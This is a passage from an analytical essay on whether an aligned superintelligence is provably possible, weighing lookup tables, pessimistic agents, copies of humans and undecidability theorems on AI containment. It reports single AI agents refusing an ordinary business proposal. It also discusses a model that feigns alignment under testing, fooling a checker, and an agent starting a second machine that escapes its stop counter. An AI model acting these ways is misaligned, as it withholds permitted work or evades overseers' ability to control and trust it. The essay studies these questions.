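The table may also be impossible to build. Suppose the world could be in only three states. There are eight ways to assign yes or no to those states, but building a device means putting the world into some state, so at most three different devices are possible. At least five assignments therefore have no device to carry them out. Roko said that he claimed only that the right function exists, and that his proof did not require a state of the world to implement it. A commenter replied that if nothing in the world can implement any suitable function, people would rightly call an aligned superintelligence impossible.

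The table would be too large to build. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, and a table covering all 2^1,000,000 inputs of that length needs about 10^301,030 rows. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Even at one atom per row, a table for inputs of 266 bits, or about 33 characters of text, would need more atoms than that.

A program can often replace a table too large to store. A table of the products of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would have about 10^40 rows, but children learn a method for multiplying such numbers that fits on one page. The method works because multiplication has a regular pattern, which most tables lack. Even for 100-bit inputs and yes-or-no answers, there are 2^(2^100) possible tables, and 2^100 is about 10^30. There are fewer than 2^(10^12 + 1) programs of up to a trillion bits, so almost none of these tables has a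 program that short. An aligned superintelligence fits into a real computer only if a fairly short program can capture the pattern in good answers. Roko believed that such a program exists, and that it would think faster than human brains and give off less heat than a team of human advisers. He may be right, but his argument does not show it.

### A superintelligence that does nothing

The commenter who raised the example of quantum gravity later gave a much shorter argument for Roko's conclusion. A very capable system can choose not to act, and if it is far more capable than people, it should also be better than they are at holding back. So if "aligned" means not making things notably worse, a superintelligence that takes itself out of action is aligned.

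They then disagreed about whether such a machine would still be a superintelligence. The commenter thought that a machine that permanently disables itself has lost its abilities. Roko said that a machine worse than humans at disabling itself would not be superintelligent by the commenter's own definition. We can resolve this by distinguishing having an ability from using it. A chess grandmaster who declines to play is still a grandmaster, but one who suffers a severe brain injury may not be. Likewise, a machine that keeps its superintelligent abilities but never uses them still fits the definition.

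The argument mostly proves how little the standard of perfect alignment requires. A superintelligence that wants to kill everyone produces no output if every wire leading out of it is cut. If *J* accepts silence for every input, this hostile mind meets the standard, because the standard depends only on outputs. But *J* need not accept silence, since an autopilot that stops responding in the middle of a flight has done something unacceptable.

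Researchers who measure alignment also have to account for the fact that a system that does nothing is trivially aligned. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on business tasks that tempted them to do harm, so it scored every answer for business value as well as ethics. Some single agents refused to write the consulting proposal they had been asked for, and received a perfect ethics score and a low business score. The single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and refusals accounted for 0.64 points of that difference.

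An inactive superintelligence also fails Carlsmith's standard, since people could not use its main beneficial abilities. It would not cure diseases or stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI.

### A maximizer that distrusts its own estimates

Roger Dearnaley, another LessWrong writer, answered Roko by sketching a system that does act. He described it as an upgrade of AIXI, the idealized reward-seeking agent. The system learns its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one. It is approximately Bayesian, meaning that it assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about people and the world and updates them as evidence comes in.

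Suppose the machine is considering a city without private cars. It predicts how desirable a representative sample of people would call that city. It gives less weight to people whose judgment is impaired, for instance by drink, illness or addiction. It predicts whether people would change their minds after thinking longer or living there for years, and corrects their ratings accordingly. It averages the ratings by some fair method, then adds them up over everyone alive and over time. Next it estimates how wrong these predictions could be and lowers the city's score to account for the uncertainty. After doing this for every state it could bring about, it picks the one with the highest score and plans how to bring it about. It repeats this procedure as it learns, so it has a reason to keep its options open and find out more about what people want.

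A critic objected that searching for the highest score is itself dangerous. Someone who needs a childminder can safely pick the highest-scoring of 20 local candidates, but the highest-scoring of all possible arrangements of matter in a space of eight cubic meters could be almost anything. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the danger with a device that searches all possible futures for one that satisfies a request. If someone asks it to get their elderly mother out of a burning building, it may blow the building up. The request sounds safe because a human helper would never consider doing this.

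Dearnaley said that marking options down for uncertainty already deals with this. He relied on the statistical fact that the winner of a large contest is usually lucky. Suppose 40 childminders are equally good, but each rating has a typical error of ten points. The top rating will probably be about 20 points too high. With 200,000 candidates, it will be about 45 points too high. A sensible machine therefore subtracts a margin that grows with the size of the search, and subtracts more from options it understands poorly. Dearnaley put the size of the search at just over four bits for a choice among 20 childminders, and at a large multiple of Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10^23) for the arrangements of matter in the cube. When choosing among those arrangements, the machine would therefore have to keep much closer to what it already knows.

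The principle is sound, but the margin it requires can be enormous. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the margin for a very large search of *b* bits is about 1.18 × √*b* standard deviations. With 10^24 bits that is more than a trillion standard deviations, and nobody has any evidence about how errors behave that far out. Dearnaley acknowledged that real errors often have fatter tails than a normal distribution, so very large errors are more common. If the tails follow a power law, the margin would have to grow exponentially with the number of bits. He also pointed out that errors are not independent. If a thousand plans depend on the same mistaken belief about human nature, they all share one error, so the number of hypotheses the machine is considering limits the effective size of the search. This helps a good deal, provided those hypotheses include the correct one.

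Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, formalized a similar idea and proved theorems about it. Their agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until they cover more than a fixed share of the total probability, say 95 percent. It then picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 percent, and the agent keeps the first two. Plan A would earn a reward of 0.9 if the first model is true and 0.1 if the second is. Plan B would earn 0.6 and 0.5. If the plans do equally well under the discarded model, an ordinary agent that maximizes its average reward chooses A. The pessimistic agent chooses B, because B's lowest reward under the two models it kept is 0.5, while A's is 0.1.

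An agent like this avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter added a mentor, who might be a human. The agent lets the mentor act in its place when it estimates that the mentor may do considerably better than its own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the chance that it asks for help falls toward zero. They also proved that, for any event that has never happened, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that the chance that it ever causes the event for the first time is as small as they like. The designers do not need to know how to define the event. The amount of pessimism needed may differ from one event to another, and the guarantee does not cover harms that have happened before.

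This is a form of tolerant alignment, and unlike Dearnaley's sketch it comes with a proof. The proof assumes that the agent's models include the true description of the world. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including a model of every computable world, but then no real computer could run the agent. According to *Against strong bayesianism*, such an ideal reasoner simulates every logically possible universe rather than thinking in any ordinary sense, so studying it tells us about as much about real thinking as studying Blockhead would. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the guarantees. The theorems also don't show that the agent would be superintelligent. They guarantee that it will do at least as well as its mentor, which could mean human level if the mentor is human.

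### Organizations of human copies

Roko's other argument starts from human brains instead of giant tables or ideal reasoners. Brains produce human behavior with a modest amount of matter and energy, and if a brain is a kind of computer, another machine could compute the same thing. In *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, he turned this into what he called a recipe for provably aligned superintelligence.

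In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Roko's strong form requires that for every human there is a machine whose outputs nobody could distinguish from that person's over about a year of life and in every ordinary mood, even using 10^30 arithmetic operations. Roko then defined an AI as aligned if it leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as continuing with the present human system of government.

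The proof replaces people with machine copies one at a time, starting with the president of the United States. If the world then turned out detectably different, the rest of the world would have told the copy from the original, and the copy would have failed the test. The copy passes by assumption, so the world must go on as before. The same argument applies to each further replacement, until machines hold every position of power. In practice, nobody would have to lose their job, because the machines could receive the same information and robots could carry out the machines' orders.

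A perfect imitation of the present system is not superintelligent, so Roko gave a more ambitious definition. Given any measure of how good an outcome is, an AI is aligned with that measure if it scores as well as the best possible team of up to 10 billion humans with Earth's resources. The members can be any humans who could exist. Replacing them with machines one by one, in imagination, shows that machines could equal the team. Roko called such a team "certainly vastly superhuman", and a well-run organization with the best possible mathematicians, doctors and diplomats would outperform any individual in almost every field. But he showed that the best team exists without showing how to find it.

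One could also run the copies faster. A commenter mentioned an older proposal to simulate the best alignment researchers at high speed and let them work on the problem for a long time. At a thousand times human speed, they would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. The replacement argument doesn't cover this case, because anyone could tell such a copy from the original by its speed.

The weakness of the step-by-step replacement is that small differences add up, a problem cryptographers know from similar arguments. Suppose each copy could raise the probability of a world war by one in a billion without any detector noticing. Eight billion such copies could together make the war certain. To keep the total change below 1 percent, each copy could change the probability by only about one in a trillion. The argument therefore has to specify how large a difference "indistinguishable" allows.

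The limit on detection is also a problem, because the detector in the proof is the rest of the world, including everyone who has not yet been replaced. At a common rough estimate of 10^15 operations a second per brain, eight billion brains would reach the limit of 10^30 operations in a day and a half. A copy could therefore pass the test as defined and still change the course of the following year. Another version of the essay sets the limit at 10^35 operations, which would last the same brains about 400 years and seems ample. Roko suggested that a detector watching only a person's immediate surroundings would work about as well, though it would make the proof less tidy.

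Most of the argument in the comments was about whether anyone could trust the copies. A clever machine with goals of its own might realize that it is being tested, imitate a human perfectly, and do what it likes once the test is over. Roko answered that such a machine fails the test, because passing requires it to act like the human in all circumstances, including when nobody is watching. His critic replied that a test has to come before the behavior matters. If a bank's new teller passes a trustworthiness test, gets the job and runs off with the money, it makes no sense to say he failed the test after all. Roko then said that his criterion is a property, like a building's center of mass, which exists whether or not anyone has measured it, rather than a procedure.

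Roko's answer is consistent, but it saves the proof by moving the whole difficulty into the premise that faithful copies exist. The recipe shows that an aligned system exists if that premise is true. It does not show how to recognize a faithful copy, so "provably" is too strong. Roko also argued that deception would be easier to rule out in a machine that only has to imitate a person, because the simplest program that does so would have no room for exotic plans. That is a claim about which programs training finds, and it could be false even if his proof is correct.

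Faithful copies may be unattainable for other reasons. One commenter put the chance of an AI passing such a strict test below 1 percent. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in a book that nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Buffalo, replied that they show only that this is impossible in practice with present mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. He added that perfect models may not be necessary. They are nearly necessary for Roko's proof, but a project that aimed only at tolerant alignment could accept rougher copies.

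Even good copies of people might form a bad organization. A commenter compared them to grains of sand, which pile up steadily until one more grain starts an avalanche. Roko replied that a group of copies behaves like the group of people it copies, including any sudden failures. That is correct as long as the organization stays the same, but it doesn't cover the new and better organization that superintelligence would require.

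Shen and colleagues found that agents that behave well individually do not necessarily behave well as a team. Groups of agents built from Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1 wrote more effective but less ethical business proposals than a single agent did. The transcripts suggest this happened because agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, left ethics out of their work, and because colleagues stopped emailing agents who raised concerns. With the next model, Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consulting tasks and almost vanished in a task about treating sepsis, but it did not shrink in a task about recommending news articles. The researchers found no consistent gap in the OpenAI models they tried. Teams are therefore not always worse than their members, but someone has to check each team separately unless its parts come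 with proofs that still hold when the parts are combined.

Another commenter objected that human organizations are already misaligned, citing dictatorship, corruption, aggression, and grand projects such as pyramids and genocides. Copies would reproduce all of these, and some people may behave worse the more power they have. Automation might help with one cause of these problems. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that anyone who delegates a task today has to rely on people whose goals often differ from their own, and an institution run by AI would not have to. But this would help only if the AIs shared the institution's goals, and faithful copies of people would keep their own ambitions. Roko accepted the criticism and said the most important thing is to do at least as well as we would without AI. By that standard, a world run by the copies could be aligned and still be terrible,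 if the world without them would have been terrible too.

| Construction | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's lookup table | Some rule for turning inputs into outputs is better than all the others | A ranking of outcomes without loops, a fixed end date, and no limit on the size of the machine |
| Superintelligence that does nothing | A mind can have superhuman abilities and never produce an unacceptable output | Silence is always acceptable, and unused abilities count |
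| Dearnaley's cautious maximizer | Nothing formally, but it is a plausible design for a machine that learns what people want | People's considered ratings are the right goal, and the machine can estimate its own errors even in enormous searches |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | With high probability, the agent itself never causes a given unprecedented event, though its mentor might, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor | The true world is among its models of the world, the mentor's way of acting is among its models of the mentor, and computing power is unlimited |
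| Copies of the people in power now | Machines could govern with the same results as people | Faithful copies exist, and their small errors do not add up |
| Copies of the best possible human team | Machines could equal the best team of up to 10 billion humans | The same, plus some way to find that team if anyone is to build it |

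## Undecidability theorems and what they rule out

Most of the theorems people cite against alignment come from the theory of computation, and nearly all of them go back to a proof Turing published in the 1930s. The theorems are correct, and they show that no single test can sort every possible program into safe and unsafe. The dispute is over what they imply for one particular, carefully built program.

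### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers halts, while one that prints "hello" and goes back to its first line never does. Other cases are much harder to settle. A program a few lines long could search for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, such that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*, and stop if it finds any. It halts only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it never halts.

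The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether the program halts on that input. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. If there were one, called *H*, it would be possible to write a program *D* that takes the code of any program, uses *H* to determine whether that program halts when its input is its own code, and does the opposite. When *D* is given its own code, it runs forever if *H* reports that it halts, and it halts if *H* reports that it runs forever. *H* is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

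In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a behavioral property, such as sometimes printing the letter X, and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem does not apply to facts about the code itself, such as its length. It does apply to alignment, because a program that prints only approved sentences is aligned and one that eventually prints something forbidden is not.

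### A program that does harm if another program halts

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to harm. They posted the proof in 2016 and published a longer version in a journal in 2021. To give the checkers every advantage, they assumed that someone could already state perfectly reliable rules for keeping people from harm. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is an algorithm Harm(*R*, *D*) that reports, for every program *R* and input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* harms people.
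2. Write a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I*, runs *T* on *I*, and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time.
3. Running *T* is only a calculation and hurts nobody. So HaltHarm harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* halts on *I*, for any *T* and *I*. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so Harm does not exist.

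If *T* is the search for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem, HaltHarm is harmless because the theorem is true, but a checker could confirm this only by proving the theorem. Other choices of *T* would require settling other mathematical questions, and no algorithm can settle them all.

According to the theorem, every checker misjudges some program. Which program that is depends on the checker, and no program is misjudged by all of them. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their 2024 paper, describes an AI that contains a copy of its own checker. The AI runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned", so the verdict is always wrong. A second checker can judge the same AI correctly by running the first one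 and reversing its verdict. Someone could then build a new AI to fool the second checker, and so on.

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever prints 2, but the question is easy to settle for many individual programs. For example, a program could run any program it is given for a million steps, then print 1 if that program has halted and 0 if it hasn't. It contains no instruction that prints anything except 0 and 1, which proves that it never prints 2, even if the program it is given is malicious.

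The Max Planck Society announced the journal version under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is much stronger than the theorem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to popular summaries of this kind. It points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers reason successfully about particular programs every day, and have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

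Undecidability does limit what can be proved about particular programs, though. Take a set of axioms that proves only true statements, and suppose that every harmless version of HaltHarm could be proved harmless from them. A checker could then run *T* while going through all possible proofs one by one. Either *T* would halt or a proof that it never halts would turn up, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, some harmless programs have no such proof. An aligned superintelligence could be one of them, in which case people might build it and never be able to prove that it was aligned. Other harmless programs may have proofs, and the theorem gives no reason to think that all the superintelligent ones lack them.

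### Checkers that may refuse or make mistakes

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. It is much easier to build a control that stops every harmful program but sometimes blocks a harmless one. For instance, it could run only programs that come with a proof of safety, since checking a proof is a mechanical task that always finishes. The Java compiler similarly rejects a program if it can't confirm that every variable has a value before the program uses it, even when a person can see that nothing would go wrong.

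The result makes a perfect containment algorithm impossible. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's coauthors, told the Max Planck Society that it in effect "makes the containment algorithm unusable", but a cautious algorithm would be unusable only if it blocked everything worth running. That depends on how many useful systems people can design with proofs of safety.

The journal version adds a remark that is not in the 2016 preprint. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people handle other undecidable problems, such as checking source code, by accepting approximate answers. They write that the best case in practice is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That rules out certainty, but tolerant alignment requires only a small enough error rate. However, the remark may concede too much, because an error rate across programs in general is weak evidence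 about a program that someone selected, or that selected itself, for its ability to pass the check. A checker that misjudges only one program in a billion offers no protection if people run that program.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard it can be to check a machine. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and leaves the most marks possible for its number of states before it halts. No algorithm can recognize the busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. They argue that a superintelligence, which has vastly more states, must be harder to check.

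In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. It showed that no five-state machine that halts from a blank tape runs longer than the existing record holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. Any machine still running after that will never stop, so there is now a method that correctly decides whether each of the roughly 63 trillion five-state machines halts. This is consistent with the undecidability theorem, which implies only that no single method works for every number of states. Size alone doesn't make a program hard to check either, since a program could have a billion lines that each print a zero.

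### Must a superintelligence be able to run every program?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that people need to check only the systems they build. They wrote that engineers have used formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, in areas such as train scheduling, but that it works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they argued, would take in the state of the world through powerful sensors, and its makers would write it in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation. They think this is unavoidable if the machine is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so they build universality into their definition of superintelligence. They also assume that the machine's language includes at least one operation that harms people.

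A program does not have every ability of the language it is written in. Python is Turing-complete, but a Python program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

Even if a superintelligence must be able to run every program, the earlier example still works if we remove the million-step limit. The program then runs any other program for as long as it takes and prints 1 if that program halts. It can simulate a universal Turing machine, and no algorithm can determine for every input whether it will print anything, but it never prints 2. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on a similar fact in step 3 of their proof, that running *T* cannot hurt anyone, whatever *T* is. A machine can therefore run every program and still provably lack some particular behavior.

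If a universal machine obeys every instruction, including "run *T* and then harm people" for any program *T*, no algorithm can decide for every instruction whether obeying it will cause harm. But if the machine refuses to harm people whatever *T* does, the answer is no for every instruction. The theorem is therefore an objection to a superintelligence that does whatever anyone orders, and few people would call such a system aligned.

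CSER also argued that people could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines and still outperforms humans at every task they routinely face, because those tasks are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues support their assumption with Turing's remark that a person who has writing materials and follows instructions strictly "is in effect a universal machine". CSER used the same remark to reply that people could carry out any program by hand, yet nobody calls them unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to do for reasons. A hospital can have good grounds to trust a nurse without solving the halting problem, even though she could simulate any Turing machine by hand.

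None of this proves that any superintelligence is safe. "Never prints 2" describes the symbols a program outputs, but people care about effects in the world. An AI that can answer only yes or no might still tell a doctor that a poisonous drug is harmless. CSER acknowledged that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, and called this a great potential source of risk.

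### Aligned systems built from proven parts

Since the same theorem rules out a general check for arbitrary AIs, Melo and colleagues recommend building AIs that are guaranteed from the start to satisfy the judge function *J*. The builder begins with a finite set of models that provably satisfy *J* and a set of operations that combine models and provably preserve this property. Any model built from the set with those operations then satisfies *J* too, without a fresh check. Similarly, because 2 is even and the sum of two even numbers is even, every sum of 2s is even.

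This yields an infinite set of aligned systems that a program could list one by one. The set need not contain anything intelligent, because models that give a few approved answers to everything could make up all of it. Melo and colleagues bring in capable systems by adding a check to any model that always halts. The combined system runs the model and passes its output to *J*. If *J* accepts the output, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a stock answer that *J* accepts. The combined system therefore satisfies *J* on every input, whatever model it contains.

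If the model inside the filter is a superintelligence and *J* accepts most of its best work, the filtered system is a superintelligence that provably satisfies *J*. This is a much more practical existence proof than a table with the right answer in every row, because the filter adds only the computation needed to run *J*. It requires that *J* always returns a verdict, that every input has an acceptable output, and that the model always halts.

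Rice's theorem applies to the judge again when the AI writes software. If the output is a program, and "acceptable" means that the program never does harm, then judging the output is the harming problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved undecidable. A stricter judge avoids this by accepting a program only if the AI supplies a proof of its safety. Then *J* always gives an answer, and the AI has to find the proof. A plan for a power station raises a similar difficulty, because judging it from the text alone would require knowing what happens when people build the station. Melo and colleagues set this difficulty aside, since they take the judge function as given.

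They compare the filter to methods that AI companies already use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's preferences, and this model acts like the judge. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are closer still, because they detect and block harmful outputs as the filter does. In both cases, however, the judge is a trained model that can make mistakes on inputs unlike its training data, so these systems lack the proof's guarantee.

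The proof also requires at least one acceptable output for every input. A machine can then, in principle, find one by testing all possible outputs in order with *J*. But a judge function can easily violate this condition. Suppose *J* for a self-driving car rejects any action that injures someone, and a child runs into the road when the car must hit either the child or a cyclist. No car can satisfy *J* in that situation, however intelligent it is. The defect is in *J*, so the sensible repair is to change it to accept the least harmful option.

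Halting is the assumption that Melo and colleagues discuss most. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so its operators cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent calls the model in a loop, which can remove the guarantee of halting, so *J* may never get an output to judge. *J* also covered only a single response from the model, not the whole course of the agent's actions.

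Their remedy is to force the agent to stop, most simply with a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. This need not make the agent stupid, since they suggest a limit on the order of 2^80 steps, which would take two weeks on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second. They also propose rewarding the system according to *U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter guarantees halting, but the reward formula does so only if the system actually pursues *U*, and whether an AI pursues the goal its makers intended is the question that Melo and colleagues set out to answer.

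An agent that halts can also leave things running. Melo and colleagues mention the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and doesn't know how to stop it. A machine might halt at the limit set by its counter, but first start a second machine that has no counter. So the judge has to examine what the agent starts as well as when it stops.

If every run is finite, alignment becomes decidable, because a checker could try every input. There are 2^*L* inputs of *L* bits, so checking every 1,000-bit input (about 125 characters of text) would take roughly 10^301 tests, which makes this kind of verification possible but impractical. Melo and colleagues also point out that deciding whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned, because the answer may be no.

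### From "cannot be predicted" to "cannot be steered"

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues went much further than either group in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, April 2026). They claimed to prove that misalignment is inevitable in any sufficiently general AI. They recommend giving up on forced alignment and instead cultivating many AIs with different goals that keep one another in check. They call this deliberate variety "agentic neurodivergence".

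Part of the argument comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Roughly, any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and that a program could list, leaves some true statements without a proof. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reason that a general AI must be computationally universal, so it will meet such statements and have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which makes its behavior unpredictable. A controlling system added on top would, they argue, have the same weakness. They contrast this with Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can settle every statement in it, so a system confined to it would be predictable, but too limited for general intelligence.

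Gödel's theorem is about which statements have proofs, not what a machine does when it fails to find one. A program could search for a proof for an hour and then print "don't know", and the theorem implies that it will sometimes do so even for true statements. This limits what the program can know but doesn't make it dangerous. People can also prove things about an AI that isn't confined to Presburger arithmetic, as the program that never prints 2 shows.

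The other part of the argument, in the Supplementary Information of *Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, reduces the halting problem to deciding whether an agent converges, meaning that its outputs settle into a stable pattern as it evolves. Given a Turing machine *M* and an input *x*, the proof constructs an agent that simulates *M* on *x* while it works. The agent's output keeps changing until the simulation halts, then settles on a constant. An algorithm that could decide convergence for every agent could therefore decide whether any *M* halts on any *x*, so no such algorithm exists.

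The proof is sound up to that point, and it has the same form as HaltHarm. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend the conclusion to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent based on a large language model. The reduction shows that no single method works for all agents, including ones built to simulate Turing machines. It does not show that any particular agent is unpredictable. Convergence is also different from alignment, since an agent that always gives the same murderous advice has converged, while a harmless one that alternates forever between "hello" and "good morning" has not.

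The paper then moves from prediction to control in a single sentence, claiming that since AI behavior is ultimately unpredictable, "steering an AI behaviour is equally impossible for exactly the same reason". The agent in the paper's proof is a counterexample, because its designer can steer it without predicting the computation inside it. If the designer adds a rule that the agent must print 0 forever after a million steps, the agent converges in every case, though nobody knows any more than before about whether *M* halts on *x*.

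Predicting a system and steering it are different abilities. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast, and astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change it. Steering a system does require predicting something about it, such as that the heater will warm the room, but not everything it will do. Undecidability rules out only a general method for predicting every system.

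The remedy that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose conflicts with the proof. They expect humans to design AIs with different goals and to side with the friendlier ones against harmful ones, but nobody could do either if it were impossible to steer an AI. They also argue that the probability of every AI turning harmful at once falls exponentially with the number of AIs, provided their objectives are independent. That is true, but the chance that at least one turns harmful also matters. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is harmful is about 65 percent. Whether the others could stop it depends on how powerful it is. Independence is also doubtful, because the researchers themselves suggest that similarities between models may come from shared biases in their training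 data.

They also ran an experiment in which language models debated ten ethical questions, on subjects such as the treatment of animals, universal basic income and genetic enhancement. One set of debates used models the researchers classed as proprietary, including versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and a human expert in AI ethics joined in to provoke them. The other set used open models, two of which had instructions to be contrarian. The provocations, made 30, 50 and 70 percent of the way through each debate, challenged the priority of human interests and pressed the models to change their minds. A debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes.

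The researchers analyzed 1,029 comments. Their main measure, the opinion stability index, falls when a model's comments shift in meaning (weighted 0.4), complexity (0.3) or emotional tone (0.3). By this measure, the proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, and they kept returning to a positive tone. The open models changed theirs often, usually under the influence of the two contrarians. The 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* reported that the proprietary models' comments formed at most five clusters of meaning, against more than 12 for the open models. The researchers took the greater variety as a sign that a mixed population of AIs would be more resilient.

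The comparison does not isolate the effect of openness, because the open models faced two contrarian machines and the proprietary models faced one human. The preprint attributes some of the difference to this. The classification is also odd, because the proprietary model that the human influenced most was Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, and the preprint also lists a version of Llama as open. A model's stability score could also fall because the model became more cheerful or moved on to a new point, without changing its position.

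The experiment does not test the theorem, which covers all possible agents over unlimited time. The researchers' rules ended every debate, and no finite set of conversations could confirm or refute the theorem. Nor did the experiment test whether variety prevents disaster, since the models could only talk and none could dominate the others. If the debates bear on the claim that steering is impossible, they count against it. The researchers credit the stability of the proprietary models to the guardrails their makers had given them, and making a model keep to a position under pressure is a way of steering it.

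### Yampolskiy's case against every kind of control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy tries to show that control and safety cannot both be complete under any kind of control. He defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and examines four kinds of control, using a self-driving car to illustrate them.

He offers a paradox against explicit control, in which the AI does exactly what it is told. In the paradox, a human gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it must disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. Either way, he concludes, the AI is not under control. He models the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on the self-referential sentence in Gödel's proof. He distinguishes the order from an impossible one such as "draw a four-sided triangle",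 which the AI would merely fail to carry out.

The paradox does show that no machine can obey every order that people can put into words. In the terms that Melo and colleagues use, "obey the order" is a judge function with no acceptable output for the input "Disobey!" As before, the designer can define control as obeying every order that it is possible to obey, and have the machine answer the rest with "I can't do that". Similarly, a pocket calculator that shows an error when someone divides by zero is still under control. The paradox also depends on the machine accepting orders about its own obedience, so it doesn't arise for a chess program that accepts only moves.

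Delegated control, in which the AI decides what is best for people, raises more serious worries. Yampolskiy's example is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". He argues that this extrapolated humanity could want very different things from living people, and that the AI would follow the extrapolated wishes, leaving living people neither in control nor safe. The extrapolated people might even decide that nobody should have children. He also cites a scenario from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in which a superintelligence concludes that the kindest way to prevent suffering is for conscious beings not to exist.

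These are good reasons to be careful about what an AI extrapolates and how far. Yampolskiy concludes more generally that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, because otherwise it would not be very useful. That does not follow. A doctor and a patient may both want the patient to recover, and the doctor is useful because she knows more about medicine. A superintelligence could likewise share people's goals and be better at finding ways to reach them.

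He regards the remaining two kinds, implicit and aligned control, as compromises that trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither. He writes that humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both". He concentrated on self-improving superintelligence, the hardest case, because a solution to it would also solve the easier ones. However, a proof that the hardest case is impossible would not show that the easier ones are too.

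He also quotes a proof that the "global" control problem, which requires every advanced AI to be under control, cannot be solved. If someone builds an advanced AI with proven safety properties, another person can copy the program, remove the safety parts and spread the altered version irreversibly. One such copy is enough to defeat global control. But the argument starts from a safe AI, so it can hardly show that none is possible. It gives a reason to worry about who gets hold of the program, and it assumes that no person or machine intervenes in time.

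Yampolskiy also draws on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Ashby also observed that a regulator that learns about disturbances only through its own errors can never be perfect. A thermostat that held a room at exactly 20 degrees would never detect an error, so it would have no information to act on. Both results suggest that humans would make poor regulators of a mind they cannot model. They matter less if the AI's own goals make it behave well, because then it needs no outside regulator to counter its every move. Imperfect regulation can also be good enough, as it is when a thermostat lets the temperature drift by half a degree.

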